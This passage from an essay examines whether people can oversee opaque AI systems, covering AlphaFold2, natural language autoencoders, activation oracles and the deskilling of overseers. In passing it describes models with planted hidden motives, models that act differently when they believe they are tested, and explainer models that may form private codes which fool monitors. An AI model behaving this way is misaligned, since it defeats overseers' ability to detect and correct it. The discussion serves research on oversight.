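She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of what scientists are doing when they use these systems, not that scientists should stop using them. She also does not object to a system that only suggests hypotheses, if scientists then test those hypotheses by other means.

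One of her examples is a small printed patch that looks to people like a psychedelic jumble of colours. When researchers put it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else it contained. Scientists would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but they might miss a subtler mistake, and no designer could tell them which mistakes to expect.

### The AlphaFold2 reply

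In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) answers with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind competition in 2020, its predictions for most of the proteins were nearly as accurate as experiments. Ortmann concludes that scientists can depend on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and convincingly established its reliability for the use in question.

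On this reply, Koskinen's second premise is true but her first is false. It also implies that premise 1 of the opacity argument is false, because biologists can use AlphaFold2 responsibly although nobody knows every relevant element of how it works. Biologists still need to trust people, but those people are now the testers. An organiser who leaked the competition's answers would betray every biologist who relied on the results.

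Ortmann is right about AlphaFold2, and this counterexample shows that Koskinen's first premise is too strong as a general rule. But AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable case, because experimenters can determine a protein's shape without the network and keep it secret until the predictions are in. For a hidden objective in a language model, there is no independently known answer to check against. Even for AlphaFold2, reliability depends on the use. It gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, and structural biologists have found amino acids with scores above 90 out of 100 whose side chains it had placed wrongly. Such an error may not matter to someone studying the protein's overall shape, but it could mislead someone designing a drug to fit that spot.

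Zakharova defends a more radical position in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025). She points out that three claims cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as such knowledge only if they follow from scientific principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. She rejects the third, arguing that AlphaFold uses principles no human knows and that its results are still knowledge because they play the right part in science as a collective enterprise. This view is harder to apply to oversight. A scientific community may know something that none of its members knows, but a particular person or body has to decide when to stop an AI system, and needs reasons for that decision.

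### Are people any less opaque?

People also oversee human experts without being able to follow their thinking. Caputo (2026) describes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* how American law has handled this since 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. Judges usually cannot redo an agency's science. During a case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Instead of relying on judges to check the science, the law requires agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, and it settles which institution is responsible for what. Courts can then often judge whether a decision was plausible, even if they cannot tell whether it was correct.

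These procedures are slow and laborious. In Caputo's example, changing one number in a limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. He wants to adapt the procedures for AI that agencies use. Each system would have a file on its purpose, tests and updates. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would need a new official procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

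Records are easy to keep for AI systems, and a language model can also give reasons, although they may not be its real ones. An official who lies to a court can lose her job, but a model can't be sanctioned this way, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it or the agency that used it.

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people demand more transparency from automated decisions than human decision-makers could provide. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that Koskinen applies the same double standard. Replacing "instrument" with "researcher" in her argument would imply that nobody, including the researcher, can take responsibility for a researcher's work, because people do not fully understand their own minds either. Peters thinks it is enough for developers to be able to design, monitor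 and control a system so that it works reliably. He notes that parents are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old whose brain they do not understand.

The example of the child shows that people can be responsible for something they do not fully understand, but not that they oversee it well. A parent who pays for a window their child broke has taken responsibility for the damage without preventing it.

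Koskinen answers the charge by arguing that scientists ask for a public justification that others can examine, rather than accepting a claim because of a colleague's private thoughts. An opaque AI system may be unable to provide such a justification. Peters replies that researchers' own reasons are often rationalisations, and there is good evidence that people rationalise. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount an experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photos. Many participants did not notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

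A reason can be useful in science even if it is a rationalisation, as long as others can check it. If a chemist misremembers how she thought of an experiment, her colleagues can still repeat it. An AI system can also provide reasons that others can check, such as a formal proof. Both people and machines sometimes make claims without giving such reasons.

There are still good reasons to treat AI differently from people. We know a lot about how people fail. Historians, for example, do not take recollections at face value because they know how memory goes wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month, and models can make errors that few human experts would make, such as mistaking a street for a toaster. That justifies asking for more evidence about AI. Researchers can also get more, because they can copy a model, run it a thousand times on the same question, record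 its activations and change them one by one. Nobody can do this to a surgeon, but that would be a strange reason to ignore such evidence about a model. Neither point makes premise 1 acceptable, however, because it would also rule out overseeing surgeons.

### Machines that put activations into words

People cannot read activations directly, so researchers have trained language models to describe them in English. The best-known method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic in May. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations h in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce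 the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor's version, ĥ, comes close to h. The score is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²),

where m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always guessed m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from that style.

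An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them unprompted. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained to make users guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. Their oracle revealed both the word and what the model was trying to do. Oracles let overseers ask about what worries them, but the question may also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente's team trained oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by as much as 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also notes that an oracle might work out the surrounding text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would.

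### How researchers checked the descriptions

Some of the best evidence for natural language autoencoders comes from cases where their descriptions led to a discovery. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for training data that could have caused this, and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

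The researchers also tested the descriptions by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

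A model's beliefs about being tested are harder to check because nobody can observe them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of such a belief on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure generally fell when researchers made prompts more realistic, as one would expect. Šekrst and Geld object that it would also fall if the model only registered that a prompt looked artificial, without believing anything about tests. The distinction may not matter much to an overseer, because either state could lead a model to behave differently in tests.

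In another version of the 2025 auditing game, AI auditors with no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. Even with an autoencoder, an overseer who relied on one such audit would probably miss the motive.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One wrongly described a text as containing the words "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch such errors by checking the text, but an invented motive is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming findings by other methods.

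### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a description can help the reconstructor find the right activations while being wrong about what they do. Suppose the description is that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score.

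The Anthropic team have some evidence that the truth of a description affects its score. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was thinking. False claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones, which suggests that a false claim can raise the score if it is close to the truth.

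Other studies support the objection:

- A good score may only show that the description summarises the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a summary is enough to tell one conversation from another. In a similar system by a researcher named Chalnev, descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.
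- The two copies may develop a private code. In artificial settings where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Fraser-Taliente's team found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But a false statement is still false in French, so a code made of false statements could survive that test.
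- A better score does not always mean a more useful description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written, and how a model might have solved a maths problem, while reconstruction continued to improve.

More encouragingly, Bazzani and Mossing also found that the small model Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions brought out information that the model had but did not use when asked directly. They made the descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

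The results are less encouraging for prediction, one of an overseer's main tasks. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen's group in which several tools that read activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Who checks the explainer?

A verbaliser is also a large neural network, and its developers call it "a black box". If an overseer may not rely on a model until someone has explained it, she may not rely on the verbaliser either. She could ask a third model to explain the verbaliser, but would then need a fourth to explain the third. A verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so describing a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens. Reading them would take about 250 hours, so the overseer would probably ask yet another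 model for a summary.

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, find the same regress in mathematics. Even a proof checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a chip, any of which may be faulty. In 1994, for example, a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip caused arithmetic errors. They conclude that trust in machine proofs remains precarious. That seems too gloomy, because even without certainty, the regress can end in something for which people have better evidence that it is reliable than they have for the model they are overseeing.

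The best place for a chain of trust to end is a small checker that people can read, where one exists, as it does for formal proofs. Anyone can understand the formula for a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score, but it measures whether two lists of numbers are similar, and an overseer wants to know whether a sentence is true. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its system first reconstructs the source text from the activations, and a separate model then answers questions using only that text. People can compare the reconstruction with the original, so they can see which step introduced an error. This mainly helps with questions about what the model read, not why it acted as it did.

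Successful predictions can also end the regress. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, the model named Sacramento as the capital instead of Austin. Anyone can read that answer without having to trust the method that suggested the experiment. An overseer would not need to test every claim this way. If interventions confirmed 95 of 100 randomly chosen claims, she would have good reason to rely on similar ones. But claims about hidden objectives are harder to test than claims about rhymes and capitals because, as Šekrst and Geld observe, researchers know the true objective only when they have planted it themselves. Success on the easy claims is therefore weak evidence about the ones overseers care about most.

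Agreement between explainers can help too, but two verbalisers that started as copies of the model under study may share its blind spots. They may also agree because both are summarising the same conversation. An overseer could test for this by giving another model only the transcript. If it reaches the same conclusion, the agreement is weak evidence of what happened inside the model under study. Agreement between different kinds of method is stronger evidence. In one case, a model ignored a rigged calculator that gave 492 as the answer to a sum, and correctly reported 491. The verbaliser descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers then traced which features had influenced the output, and the results supported the same explanation.

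Machine explainers do not have to lead to an endless regress, but they cannot end it without people who choose the experiments, notice when a description makes no sense, and judge whether two methods are independent. That work takes expertise, which people can lose.

### When overseers get out of practice

People learn to judge work largely by doing it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, warns that AI takes over the practice its overseers need. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, instead of writing them, may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. If so, oversight could get worse as AI systems improve, because people hand over more work to them and practise less.

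The article's main evidence comes from flight simulators, where professional pilots overlooked problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, in around 55% of cases, even though information that would have revealed the error was available. This is good evidence that people rely too much on automation, but weaker evidence that they lose skill, since a pilot who could still fly well might make the same mistake. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to compare how well people work without the system before and after a long period of using it. The article also cites Anthropic's data on which jobs use AI most, but acknowledges that the company declines to predict widespread deskilling.

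The worry is still reasonable, and it applies to testers and auditors as well as operators. Ortmann's reply to Koskinen depends on researchers who can evaluate an opaque system properly. If they leave test design to AI for long enough, there may be nobody left who can tell a good test from a bad one.

How much skill an overseer needs depends on the work. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can easily check a finished one, but noticing a clause missing from a contract takes experience. Where checking takes experience, the article recommends that overseers regularly practice without AI, as pilots have to fly without the autopilot, and prove that they can override the system when they should. An employer could test this by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Practice would use up some of the time that AI saves. A law firm whose reviewers drafted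 one contract in ten without AI would give up about a tenth of the drafting time it had hoped to save.
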